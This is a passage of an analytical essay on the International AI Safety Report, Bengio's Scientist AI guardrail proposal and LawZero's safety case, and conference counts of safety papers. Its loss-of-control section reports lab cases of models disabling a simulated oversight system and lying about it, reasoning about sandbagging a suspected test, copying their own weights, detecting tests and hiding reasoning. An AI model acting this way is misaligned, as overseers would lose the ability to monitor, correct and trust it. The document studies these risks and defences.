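The main new concern in the October 2025 update of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) was that some models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Such a model could behave well in tests and then act differently once released. The November update, published under the same main title (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about safeguards. One way to catch a model misbehaving is to read the reasoning it writes down before answering. But training a model on what its reasoning reveals can teach it to hide suspicious steps while still misbehaving.

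By February 2026, the section on loss of control cited experiments instead of theorems. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. OpenAI's o3 produced reasoning about whether a task might be a test and whether to fail it on purpose. Another model copied files to a new server after researchers told it the files were its own weights. Bengio and colleagues stressed that these were laboratory results and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In tests of self-replication, for example, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

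The writers don't explain why the mathematics disappeared. The first two editions had already listed its weaknesses, so dropping it made the section stronger.

The second report also says that control can be lost only if a system is capable enough, tends to use its abilities harmfully, and works in a setting that gives it the opportunity. In September 2026 Bengio said that all three conditions had come together in the Hugging Face attack, "in a real system, not a laboratory". Seven months earlier, a heading in the second report had read "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". The UN panel Bengio was speaking for was more cautious. It called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson and did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

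### "Some experts"

Each edition of the report divides opinion on the likelihood of loss of control into groups. In 2024, some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2025 edition changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". The 2026 edition has only two groups, those who find loss of control implausible and those who think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. The second group could include people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 60%.

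No edition gives the number of researchers who hold each view. The 2026 section cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the opposite view, but these counts don't show how many researchers agree with each. The sections also omit the 5% survey figure that Bengio uses in his own essays. The writers do include probabilities for other risks when a source supplies them. For example, the October update repeats the British cyber security agency's forecast that AI will almost certainly (95–100% confidence) make cyberattacks more effective by 2027.

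According to the second report, experts disagree about loss of control because they differ over what future AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The interim report's section on loss of control uses the word "extinction" only when quoting the 2023 statement, and notes that the statement doesn't mention loss of control. Extinction is more prominent in both full editions, where the section's opening summary reports that some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Neither of the 2025 updates uses the word in its main text.

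Bengio is much blunter when he speaks for himself than in the report. The second report states that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. The Hugging Face attack, which happened between the two statements, explains part of the change in tone. The rest probably comes from his role as chair, because he has to write sentences that Narayanan and Hinton can both put their names beside.

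### Preprints, company papers and forum ideas

The rules allow sources without peer review as long as they are "high-quality", and the writers rely on this heavily. Of 87 consecutive entries in the second report's reference list for the neighbouring section on reliability, 36 are preprints and another 8 are company documents such as product announcements and technical reports. Some of those preprints have since passed review elsewhere, but about half the entries name no journal, conference or other independent publisher.

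In the sections on loss of control, the share of cited works with an asterisk rose from 14% in the interim report to 29% in the first full report, then fell to 17%. The 2025 edition relied on tests that companies had run on their own models, and its writers warned that commercial incentives might bias such evidence. By 2026, more of the testing came from outside the companies, including the UK AI Security Institute's work on self-replication. The asterisks understate company involvement, because a preprint doesn't get one if fewer than half of its authors work for companies.

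Ideas from the alignment forums reached the report by different routes. The agent that ran past the coin appears in both full editions, and that experiment had passed review at ICML. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "deceptive alignment", for a system that only appears to share its overseers' goals, in a 2019 preprint and a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. The January 2025 edition included the term among its key definitions, with a warning that researchers had mainly studied it in artificial settings. The 2026 section drops the term and replaces "scheming" with "oversight evasion". It keeps the concern behind both terms but describes it through a system's behavior rather than its hidden goals.

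A citation in the report brings such work to the attention of ministers and regulators. It does not replace peer review, because the panel and the outside reviewers comment on the summary and don't rerun the experiments. A later paper can also cite the report for a finding that rests on one preprint, and readers may mistake this for independent confirmation.

The second report also covers Bengio's own research. Among possible remedies, it describes AI systems that predict without pursuing goals and suggests using them to oversee less trustworthy agents, which is the approach he is developing at LawZero. The title page gives his affiliation, but the passage doesn't mention the connection.

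### Is it an IPCC for AI?

The UK government said the report's principles were inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations. The report and the IPCC both summarise existing studies, draw on experts nominated by governments, and avoid telling governments what to do.

But the IPCC belongs to its 195 member governments, whose delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but it also gives every delegation a chance to weaken the wording. Bengio's panel, by contrast, can only advise. The IPCC also does two things that the AI report's 2024 rules don't require. It assigns probabilities to words, so that "likely" means at least 66%, and it publishes reviewers' comments along with the authors' replies.

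The looser procedure is much faster. Bengio's team wrote the interim report in about six months, whereas an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. An AI report on that schedule would be out of date long before it appeared. Adding a probability scale would take little time, however, and the writers would have to either say what "sufficiently likely" means or admit that they can't.

The UN's AI panel has a firmer mandate because the General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa.

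### Governments and critics

A government backs the report mainly by nominating someone to the panel. China has done so for every edition. The United States had a nominee for the first two and was still on the list in July 2025, but not in February 2026. Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the second report, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a blog post that condemned the decision. The second edition had nominees from 29 countries (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Some descriptions say more than 30 because they also count the UN, the EU and the OECD.

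No experts left the work because of the American withdrawal. Researchers at American universities still wrote and reviewed much of the second edition, and the leading American companies commented on it. But the US government, which has more power over those companies than any other government, no longer has its name on the findings.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the panel, made the sharpest recorded criticism from inside it, in an appendix to the interim report. He found the report's tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on education, democracy and human rights. No other member recorded a dissent in that edition, though some may have objected in private.

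Bengio had already promised a broader next edition, and the first full report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second report dropped all four as topics to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio said that rigorous analysis was most valuable where uncertainty was greatest, and that the narrower scope would avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that panel's preliminary report covers human rights and democracy, which Seoighe had asked for.

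## What is Scientist AI, and would it work?

Scientist AI is Bengio's design for an AI that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own. He wants scientists to use it as a research tool and developers to use it as a guardrail, a separate system that blocks an agent's proposed actions when it estimates the risk is too high. By late 2026 his nonprofit, LawZero, had published a mathematical argument for the design's safety, but its papers described no working version. The argument gives good reasons to expect such a system to have fewer hidden goals than today's agents. It doesn't establish whether anyone can build one capable enough to check the most advanced agents.

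The idea dates from May 2023, when Bengio published an essay on "AI scientists" that would build theories and answer questions but take no actions in the world. His essay on rogue AIs appeared the same month. In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and in June Bengio launched LawZero to carry it out (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that his own research had long taken human intelligence as its model, including people's capacity to pursue goals, and asked whether that was still wise.

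### How the design works

Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They think an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. Its only output is a probability, which limits its ability to act, and its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, which should keep it from acquiring goals. It also has no memory between questions and always gives the same answer to the same question, so it can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next unless someone feeds its earlier answers back in.

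The design has a world model, which proposes theories of cause and effect to explain the data, and an inference system, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Inference is harder. Estimating how likely grass is to be wet if it is raining is easy, but estimating how likely it is that rain made the grass wet requires considering snow, sprinklers and everything else that wets grass. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. But the rules can be used to generate unlimited practice games, and the team hopes a world model could be used in the same way to generate practice questions for the inference system.

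Each theory's weight in the average is its Bayesian posterior, the probability that the theory is true given the data. It depends on how well the theory predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) · P(T) / Σ P(D | T′) · P(T′)

T is a theory and D is the data. P(D | T) is how probable the data would be if T were true, and P(T), the prior, is the theory's probability before seeing the data. The sum over every candidate theory T′ makes the weights add up to 1. In this design, the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories have higher priors. If the only two candidate theories fit the data equally well but one is three bits longer, the shorter theory gets a weight of about 0.9 and the longer one about 0.1. New data that was 100 times more probable under the longer theory would raise its weight to about 0.93.

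Human writing is awkward data for such a system because people lie and make mistakes. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like it. Scientist AI would record as fact only that a particular person wrote it at a particular time, and would estimate the probability that the claim is true. Users could then ask whether the claim is true, not just what a person would say about it.

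Scientist AI is given only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as statements that somebody made. The Logic missed this distinction when it described the system as built on "demonstrably true and false statements".

### A guardrail at work

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose two theories about the patch remain plausible. Under the reassuring theory, which has a weight of 0.9, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. Under the pessimistic theory, which has a weight of 0.1, it is 20%. The guardrail averages them:

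P(harm | D) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0209

The estimate is 2.09%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the patch. A system that used only the likelier theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed the patch. Ordinary training often settles on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well, and Bengio and colleagues regard averaging as an important protection against this overconfidence.

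A stricter rule would use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. The table applies both rules to the patch, using a 1% threshold and counting a theory as plausible if its weight is at least 0.5%.

| Weight of the pessimistic theory | Average estimate | Averaging rule | Highest plausible estimate | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.09% | Block | 20% | Block |
| 1% | 0.30% | Allow | 20% | Block |
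| 0.1% | 0.12% | Allow | 0.1% | Allow |

Under the 2025 proposal, the guardrail would block an action if the estimated chance of harm is too high, or if the action is harmful under any reasonable reading of the safety instructions. The second rule is also Bengio's answer to the loopholes in his climate example, because a guardrail that considers several readings of an instruction can block a plan that only one of them rules out.

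The strict rule makes sense for disasters that nobody can undo. But once a theory passes the cutoff, its probability no longer matters. Someone can nearly always think of a way for an action to go wrong, so a guardrail with a very low cutoff would block almost everything. People have to choose the cutoff and the threshold, and they can't use Bayes' formula to decide what risk is acceptable.

### What LawZero has built and proved

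LawZero's research page lists three papers, none of which describes a working Scientist AI. Two are the 2025 proposal and a non-technical overview of it. The third reports experiments on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by masking part of that activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly, and they could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart.

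Developers have used such masking in training, and some add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training. That would be a reason to distrust good behaviour in training, which supports LawZero's worry about ordinary models but isn't evidence that Scientist AI would do better.

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He had already outlined a safety case in an October 2025 talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*. The formal version is a theoretical paper with no experiments. It came out on 2 July 2026, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

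In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare a trained predictor, Q, with the exact posterior it is supposed to approximate. They call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, never on the effects of giving them. Training measures how far Q is from this target and moves it closer. Developers may not reward Q for the effects of its answers, or choose between versions of Q on that basis. Q can still learn to predict those effects, but nothing in its training favours one effect over another.

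Training might still pass through a dangerous version of Q on the way to the target. The authors count a version as dangerous if using it, with its own guardrail attached, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They sort all possible versions into bands by their distance from the target and prove that, at any point in training,

P(Q is dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous versions in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous version would be at most one in 10,000.

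The proof is a few lines of algebra, assuming that C exists. The authors acknowledge this, and also that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. The theorem therefore gives no actual probability, and the case for safety depends on informal arguments that both numbers are small.

The case for a small C is more convincing. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it can directly find the rare systems that are good at steering events. Without those rewards, training could find them only by accident. This fits OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, in which training had reinforced cheating.

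The authors explain why R should be tiny by imagining a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to many users would require the guardrail to miss, say, 100 critical moments for each of 100 people. If it had a 1% chance of missing each moment and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The authors say the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

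But the number is that small only if the errors are independent, and a neural network's errors often share a cause. If a guardrail consistently underestimated the harm done by flattery, that one flaw could produce all 10,000 misses, and the chance might be closer to 1%. According to the paper's own appendix, the argument for rarity can fail if the errors that matter are ones that training barely penalises.

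R is also hard to check, because the bands that matter most contain accurate predictors and a network with random settings is almost never accurate. The paper proposes searching for dangerous versions among networks with similar error. This search would refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim, even if it found none.

The safety case needs several other things to be true:

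- The data must reveal the hazard. An honest predictor will miss a danger that its evidence gives no sign of.
- Small risks must not add up to a large one. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If each of 1,000 answers added 0.01 and the increases simply summed to 10, they would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%.
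- Someone must find a reliable way to separate facts from claims across the training data. The paper specifies what this step should achieve but gives no complete algorithm.

The paper excludes deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, groups of interacting predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of Scientist AI. It also gives a weaker result that doesn't require C to be small. With enough computing power, Q approaches the posterior and becomes safe if the posterior with its guardrail is safe. This doesn't rule out danger earlier in training.

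### Can anyone compute the answers?

Nobody can average over every possible theory, so LawZero plans to approximate the average with neural networks, including generative flow networks, a 2021 method that learns to produce candidates in proportion to a score, such as a theory's probability. Work on these networks is probably the research on deliberate reasoning that added to Bengio's alarm in early 2023. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make such a system more accurate and therefore safer, whereas it has made some current models better at deception.

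They also explain that the approximation can fail if the search misses a good theory. They compare the search to looking for every mountain on Earth with poor eyesight and only an altimeter. You can make good guesses from the terrain, but you can't be sure you've found them all. In the patch example, a system that never found the pessimistic theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% instead of 2.09% and approve the patch.

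The team's remedies are to start with every theory human scientists have proposed and to leave a safety margin for errors. Both should help, but neither guarantees that the system will find the theory that matters. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised problems whose theories were short enough for fairly small networks to generate. The risk of missing the right theory seems the most serious technical objection, because a guardrail matters most in new situations, where a theory is most likely to be missing.

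The network might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, an independent institute. Bengio and colleagues propose making the system write out the intermediate claims behind an answer and assign a probability to each. A false explanation should then create inconsistencies, which training would penalise. They accept that this is only a partial solution, since a network may represent things it can't put into words.

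Christiano also suggested in 2016 that some theories in the average could contain hidden agendas. The 2025 reply argues that ten extra bits of instructions would cut such a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, and that planning a takeover would use computing power the system needs for accurate predictions. It still calls for more research on the threat. Unlike Bengio's 2023 essay on rogue AIs, these papers name the people outside academic machine learning who first raised such problems.

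### Could its answers change what they predict?

Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 5% chance, customers stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it publishes 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 95%. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system trained only for accuracy could publish either one, and its choice would strongly affect whether the bank fails.

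In 2025 the team suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That removes the feedback, but it answers a question about a different world from the one in which customers read the forecast. The 2026 paper has the predictor estimate the effect of publishing each possible forecast q. A forecast is consistent if it remains correct after people react to it:

q = Q(failure | the system publishes q)

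When several forecasts pass this test, a separate program chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. If none passes, the program can choose the one that comes closest. This is a good answer to the worry that the predictor would steer the bank towards some goal of its own. Somebody still has to write a rule that affects whether the bank survives, but other people can object to it.

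### Could someone turn it into an agent?

A user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this loop. Bengio and colleagues accept this and propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check the answers for danger, backed by security measures and laws. But someone who stole the system could remove this check.

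Scientist AI could lower the chance of dangerous misalignment and raise the chance that defences hold, both of which are factors in the risk formula from Bengio's 2023 FAQ. It would do much less about deliberate misuse, which Bengio had called the fastest route to a rogue AI.

Guarding another company's agent is harder than guarding Scientist AI itself, because a capable agent may search for harmful actions that the guardrail will wrongly approve. The 2025 proposal therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm able to withstand such a search would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but that their own argument doesn't need a perfect definition. That is reasonable for a theorem about a predictor that doesn't look for loopholes, but the agent being guarded might look for them.

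The theorem concerns the chance that training makes the predictor itself dangerous. It doesn't address whether the predictor can catch every dangerous plan from someone else's agent. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) therefore overstated the result when it said the safety case backs an AI built to block "the models you're already running". *AI Safety* argues more modestly that Scientist AI could be one layer of protection alongside other, partly independent checks.

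### Would agents outcompete it?

Companies sell agents because customers want software that carries out tasks. LawZero proposes keeping the predictor free of goals and putting any necessary actions in ordinary code around it, which people can read and audit. In research, Scientist AI could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people could run them. That seems workable for much of science, but it is less attractive for a company whose product has to take thousands of small actions quickly, since every check takes time and computing power.

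A guardrail is also expensive because it must match the agent's abilities. LawZero started with $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, less than half of what OpenAI's head said GPT-4 had cost. LawZero might need less data than the leading companies if its world model can generate useful practice questions, but nobody has shown this at those companies' scale.

The 2025 proposal's short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. This is much cheaper than training one from scratch, but an existing model has already learned to imitate people. LawZero's safety case requires training from scratch for this reason, so it doesn't cover the version LawZero could deploy soonest. Bengio and colleagues do think experiments with an adapted model could provide evidence for the approach.

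How much this matters depends on how dangerous imitation is, and researchers on the project may not fully agree about that. Michael Cohen, a coauthor of both papers, published "Imitation learning is probably existentially safe" with Marcus Hutter in AI Magazine in 2025. If they are right, an adapted language model might be an acceptable guardrail, and there would be less need for an expensive new kind of AI.

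### Has anyone outside the project checked it?

The 2025 proposal and the 2026 safety case are both preprints, with no journal or conference acceptance listed. Ten of the safety case's 16 authors list LawZero as an affiliation. The team raised and answered the most detailed objections itself. That makes the papers easier to judge, but an outside reviewer might have questioned more closely whether a network's errors are independent.

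Some of the components have passed peer review. The 2021 paper on generative flow networks appeared at NeurIPS. Later papers applied the method to theories of cause and effect (at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI) and to language models' reasoning (at ICLR). Reviewers could judge those papers as work on sampling from complicated probability distributions without taking a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

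## Did machine-learning conferences and journals accept more work on extreme risks after 2023?

Machine-learning conferences accepted far more papers on AI safety after 2023, but few of those papers dealt directly with extreme risks. In the most detailed count, safety papers rose from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025. Most of the new papers are about how language models work internally, how users can break their safeguards, or how to train them to behave well. The timing fits both Hinton's and Bengio's warnings and the arrival of ChatGPT. The topics that grew are mostly ones that chatbots made practical to study.

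### Two counts

Silva and Oduro (2026) published the detailed count in *Whose Safety?*. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. About three quarters of the papers come from four general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), about a fifth from three language-processing conferences, and 2.5% from three small AI ethics conferences.

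Language models sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave each paper one of four labels: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety papers were those mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. The model was told to keep doubtful cases, and it labelled 3,172 papers as safety. In the second stage, a related model reread those papers and scored how central safety was to each, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Removing the papers that scored 1 left 2,182.

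For its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI searched six conferences, the four general ones and two of the ethics ones, for keywords related to "responsible AI", a broader subject that includes privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. About 8% of papers at each general conference in 2025 were on responsible AI, a share the report describes as flat since 2019. Among the responsible AI papers, the number on security and safety grew from 276 in 2023 to 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025.

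The table compares the two counts. Stanford HAI doesn't report the share of papers on security and safety, so the last column shows its counts divided by the number of papers Silva and Oduro collected from the same six conferences.

| Year | Safety papers (Silva and Oduro) | Share of ten conferences | Security and safety papers (Stanford HAI) | Approximate share of six conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
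| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2021–22 | 126 | 0.7% | 500 | 3.9% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 521 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 641 | 4.0% |

The ten conferences nearly doubled in size between 2023 and 2025, so the number of safety papers would almost certainly have grown anyway. If safety's share had stayed at 1.5%, the conferences would have accepted about 300 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. By this count, safety also overtook ethics in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers throughout.

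In the Stanford figures, security and safety made up about the same share of papers at the six conferences in 2025 as in 2021 and 2022. The number of these papers rose mostly because the conferences grew.

### Why the counts differ

The two counts differ mainly because they define safety differently. For 2020, Stanford HAI found 168 papers, while Silva and Oduro found 34 across a larger set of conferences. Stanford HAI's example of safety is an industrial control system that falls back to manual control when it detects too many anomalies. Engineers were publishing work like that long before ChatGPT. If its share of conference papers shrank while work on chatbots grew, Stanford HAI's broad category could stay level while Silva and Oduro's narrower one grew rapidly.

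A third classification makes this more plausible. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) defines safety broadly enough to include robustness and verification. Silva and Oduro's collection contained 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva and Oduro had classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The two teams agreed much more closely about ethics.

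Stanford HAI also covered a different set of conferences, leaving out the three on language processing, which accepted 4,200 papers in 2025 and are a natural place for research on chatbots. It has a separate category for transparency and explainability, which probably contains much of the interpretability research that Silva and Oduro count as safety. It is also hard to tell from a keyword search whether "alignment" refers to human values or to lining up two images, which is why Silva and Oduro used language models instead.

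The narrower count is more useful for extreme risks because it is meant to isolate work on highly capable systems. The Stanford figures are a reason to doubt that this count shows conferences became more interested in responsible AI as a whole. Neither count is directly comparable with the Science paper's estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, because that estimate wasn't limited to these conferences.

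### How far to trust the narrow count

The weakest part of the classification is the second-stage filter. Silva and Oduro had a model from another family, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples of papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first stage and 85% of the time on which ones passed the filter. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because both models passed most papers and would often have agreed by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

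κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for the filter was 0.46, which is conventionally considered only moderate agreement. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of papers: (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. One of the two authors, who is not a neutral judge, reviewed the 34 disputed papers and agreed with the main model on 29.

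This makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the trend is the same with or without the filter. Without it, safety's share is 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year.

The labelling rules are a bigger problem for judging whether researchers' concerns changed. They classify defending an image classifier against malicious inputs as reliability work, but defending a language model against them as safety work. A team that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore have moved into the safety category, even if it had never thought about catastrophe. Some of the category's growth comes from researchers switching to language models.

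Silva and Oduro also saw only titles and abstracts. Authors often use the introduction to explain why a problem matters, as Langosco and colleagues did in their paper on the coin game. Fear of extinction could motivate a similar paper today without appearing in the data.

The authors set out to argue that AI safety ignores harm to Black people. They report that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none names a Black community. That aim gives them some interest in showing that safety has overtaken ethics. They also plan to release their full prompts and data only after a venue accepts the paper. But they define safety more narrowly than most, so they can't have inflated the total by counting everything that anyone calls safety.

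Neither count includes rejected papers. These conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions, so 1,282 accepted safety papers might mean about 5,000 submitted ones. If submissions on safety rose eightfold and reviewers treated them as before, acceptances would also rise eightfold. Conferences published much more of this work, but the increase doesn't show that reviewers became more sympathetic to it.

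### What the accepted papers study

Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main topic. Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers. The table lists these and some smaller topics closer to the dangers Hinton and Bengio describe.

| Topic | What researchers study | Papers, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works inside | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attacks that make a model misbehave | 422 |
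| Alignment training | Training models to act as people intend | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI whose work people can't easily check | 113 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of goal-directed agents | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead the people overseeing them | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model could do serious harm | 11 |
| Control | Using an AI safely even if it works against its overseers | 2 |
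| Biorisk | Whether AI could help cause biological disasters | 1 |

The last four topics add up to 28 papers, which is 1.3% of the safety papers and 0.04% of all papers the ten conferences accepted. Silva and Oduro, who are critics of the field, were surprised that so little safety research covered the dangers used to justify it.

The true number is probably higher. A paper that tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a pathogen may well be classified as red-teaming, and one that looks for signs of lying inside a model may well be classified as interpretability. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints, and tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of dangerous abilities would naturally go. A more generous count might add scalable oversight, agent foundations, monitoring (18 papers) and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave (3 papers). That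 would bring the total to 199 papers, which is seven times as many but still only about 0.3% of all accepted papers.

Agent foundations, the topic closest to the older forum discussions, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The conferences accepted slightly more papers on it, eight compared with six, but the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva and Oduro's statement that the topic "almost disappeared" is therefore misleading. Its share of all accepted papers fell by about half.

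Interpretability also lost share, as the group of topics it belongs to fell from 56% of safety papers to about 33%, but the number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to more than 400. Papers on attacking, defending, training and testing language models grew fastest, from a combined 18% of safety papers to 60%.

Most safety papers look like ordinary machine learning, so a reviewer could accept many of them without having an opinion on whether AI might cause human extinction. About 94% measure their results with automated scores, while only about 1% study people. In 37% of abstracts, the authors don't describe any harm. Even under the narrow definition, interpretability research on toy models can count as safety if it gives general insight into models.

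### Does the timing point to Hinton and Bengio?

A conference paper can only respond to events before its submission deadline, which is usually several months before the conference:

- ICLR 2023 closed on 28 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.
- ICML 2023 closed in late January 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4 and Hinton's departure from Google.
- NeurIPS 2023 closed in mid-May 2023, about two weeks after Hinton left and two weeks before the extinction statement.
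- AAAI 2024 closed in mid-August 2023.
- ICLR 2024 closed on 28 September 2023, almost five months after Hinton left.

Researchers submitting to NeurIPS in May 2023 could have added a sentence about Hinton to a finished paper, but they could hardly have planned and run a new study because of him. AAAI 2024 and ICLR 2024 were the first big general conferences to leave time for that, and 2024 was the first full year in which the warnings could have affected which projects researchers chose. Safety's share rose from 1.5% to 4.0% that year. Silva and Oduro note that this fits accounts dating the rise of AI safety as an institution to 2023.

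But the share was already growing by about 45% a year between 2020 and 2023. It reached 1.5% in 2023, double the average for the previous two years, and most of that year's papers were well under way before Hinton and Bengio's warnings. At the same growth rate, the share would have reached 3.1% in 2025, or about 630 papers, roughly half the actual total of 1,282. This projection is crude because it starts from only 34 papers, but it suggests that something sped up the growth after 2023.

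The release of ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation for any increase. It came five months before Hinton left Google, so annual counts can't separate its effect from that of the warnings. ChatGPT also helped prompt Hinton and Bengio to speak out, so a rise in safety research soon afterward would be likely even if their warnings had influenced no researchers.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined five machine-learning conferences from 2017 to 2025 and concluded that research topics change in abrupt jumps. Over that period, ICLR alone grew about nineteenfold, from 198 papers. The study links the growth of the conferences to investment, a larger research community and easier publishing, but makes no claim about causes. A jump in work on extreme risks during those years could therefore have happened without Hinton and Bengio's warnings.

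### Why chatbots made safety easier to publish

Before ChatGPT, people who wanted to study a misaligned AI mostly had to prove theorems or build toy examples, such as the game in which an agent ran past a coin. After it, they could study a product that millions of people used. Users kept finding jailbreaks, which gave researchers a concrete failure, a company that wanted to fix it, and a simple way to measure progress:

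attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

If a defence cuts the success rate of attacks from 60% to 5%, researchers have an obvious result to publish and the next team can try to beat it, but a claim about how a superintelligent agent would behave gives them no comparable result to publish or improve on.

By 2025, one prominent way to present AI safety was as developers' control over how their models behave. An invited speaker at ICLR that year described it as letting developers "strictly enforce desired policies" on their models and resist jailbreaks. In the abstract, the speaker mentioned that systems are becoming more powerful and that bad actors could misuse them, which overlaps with Bengio's concerns. But a company would also need these defences to prevent its chatbot from producing embarrassing output.

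The increase was mostly in papers on jailbreaks, safeguards and alignment training, as one would expect if chatbots were the main cause. If the warnings had been the main cause, there would probably have been more papers on deception, dangerous abilities and loss of control. Silva and Oduro also connect the change in topics to the deployment of chat models.

This test isn't decisive. A researcher who fears extinction may sensibly choose to work on interpretability, because it has good tools and might reveal whether a model is lying. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors recommended interpretability, robustness and oversight as research priorities. The warnings might also have led a doctoral student to choose red-teaming over an unrelated topic, and the published paper wouldn't show it.

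Growth before 2023 also suggests that advances in technology played a part. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications on AI safety, which they define broadly, had been growing since 2016, and they assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. Hinton and Bengio were not yet campaigning publicly about extinction, although Bostrom's book and Musk's grants had already drawn attention to the subject.

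Language models therefore explain most of the growth better than Hinton and Bengio's warnings do. The warnings may have added to it by persuading people to work on safety and by making that work more respectable. Finding out would require asking researchers why they chose their projects, or checking whether papers cite the warnings.

### Rules, tracks and a prize

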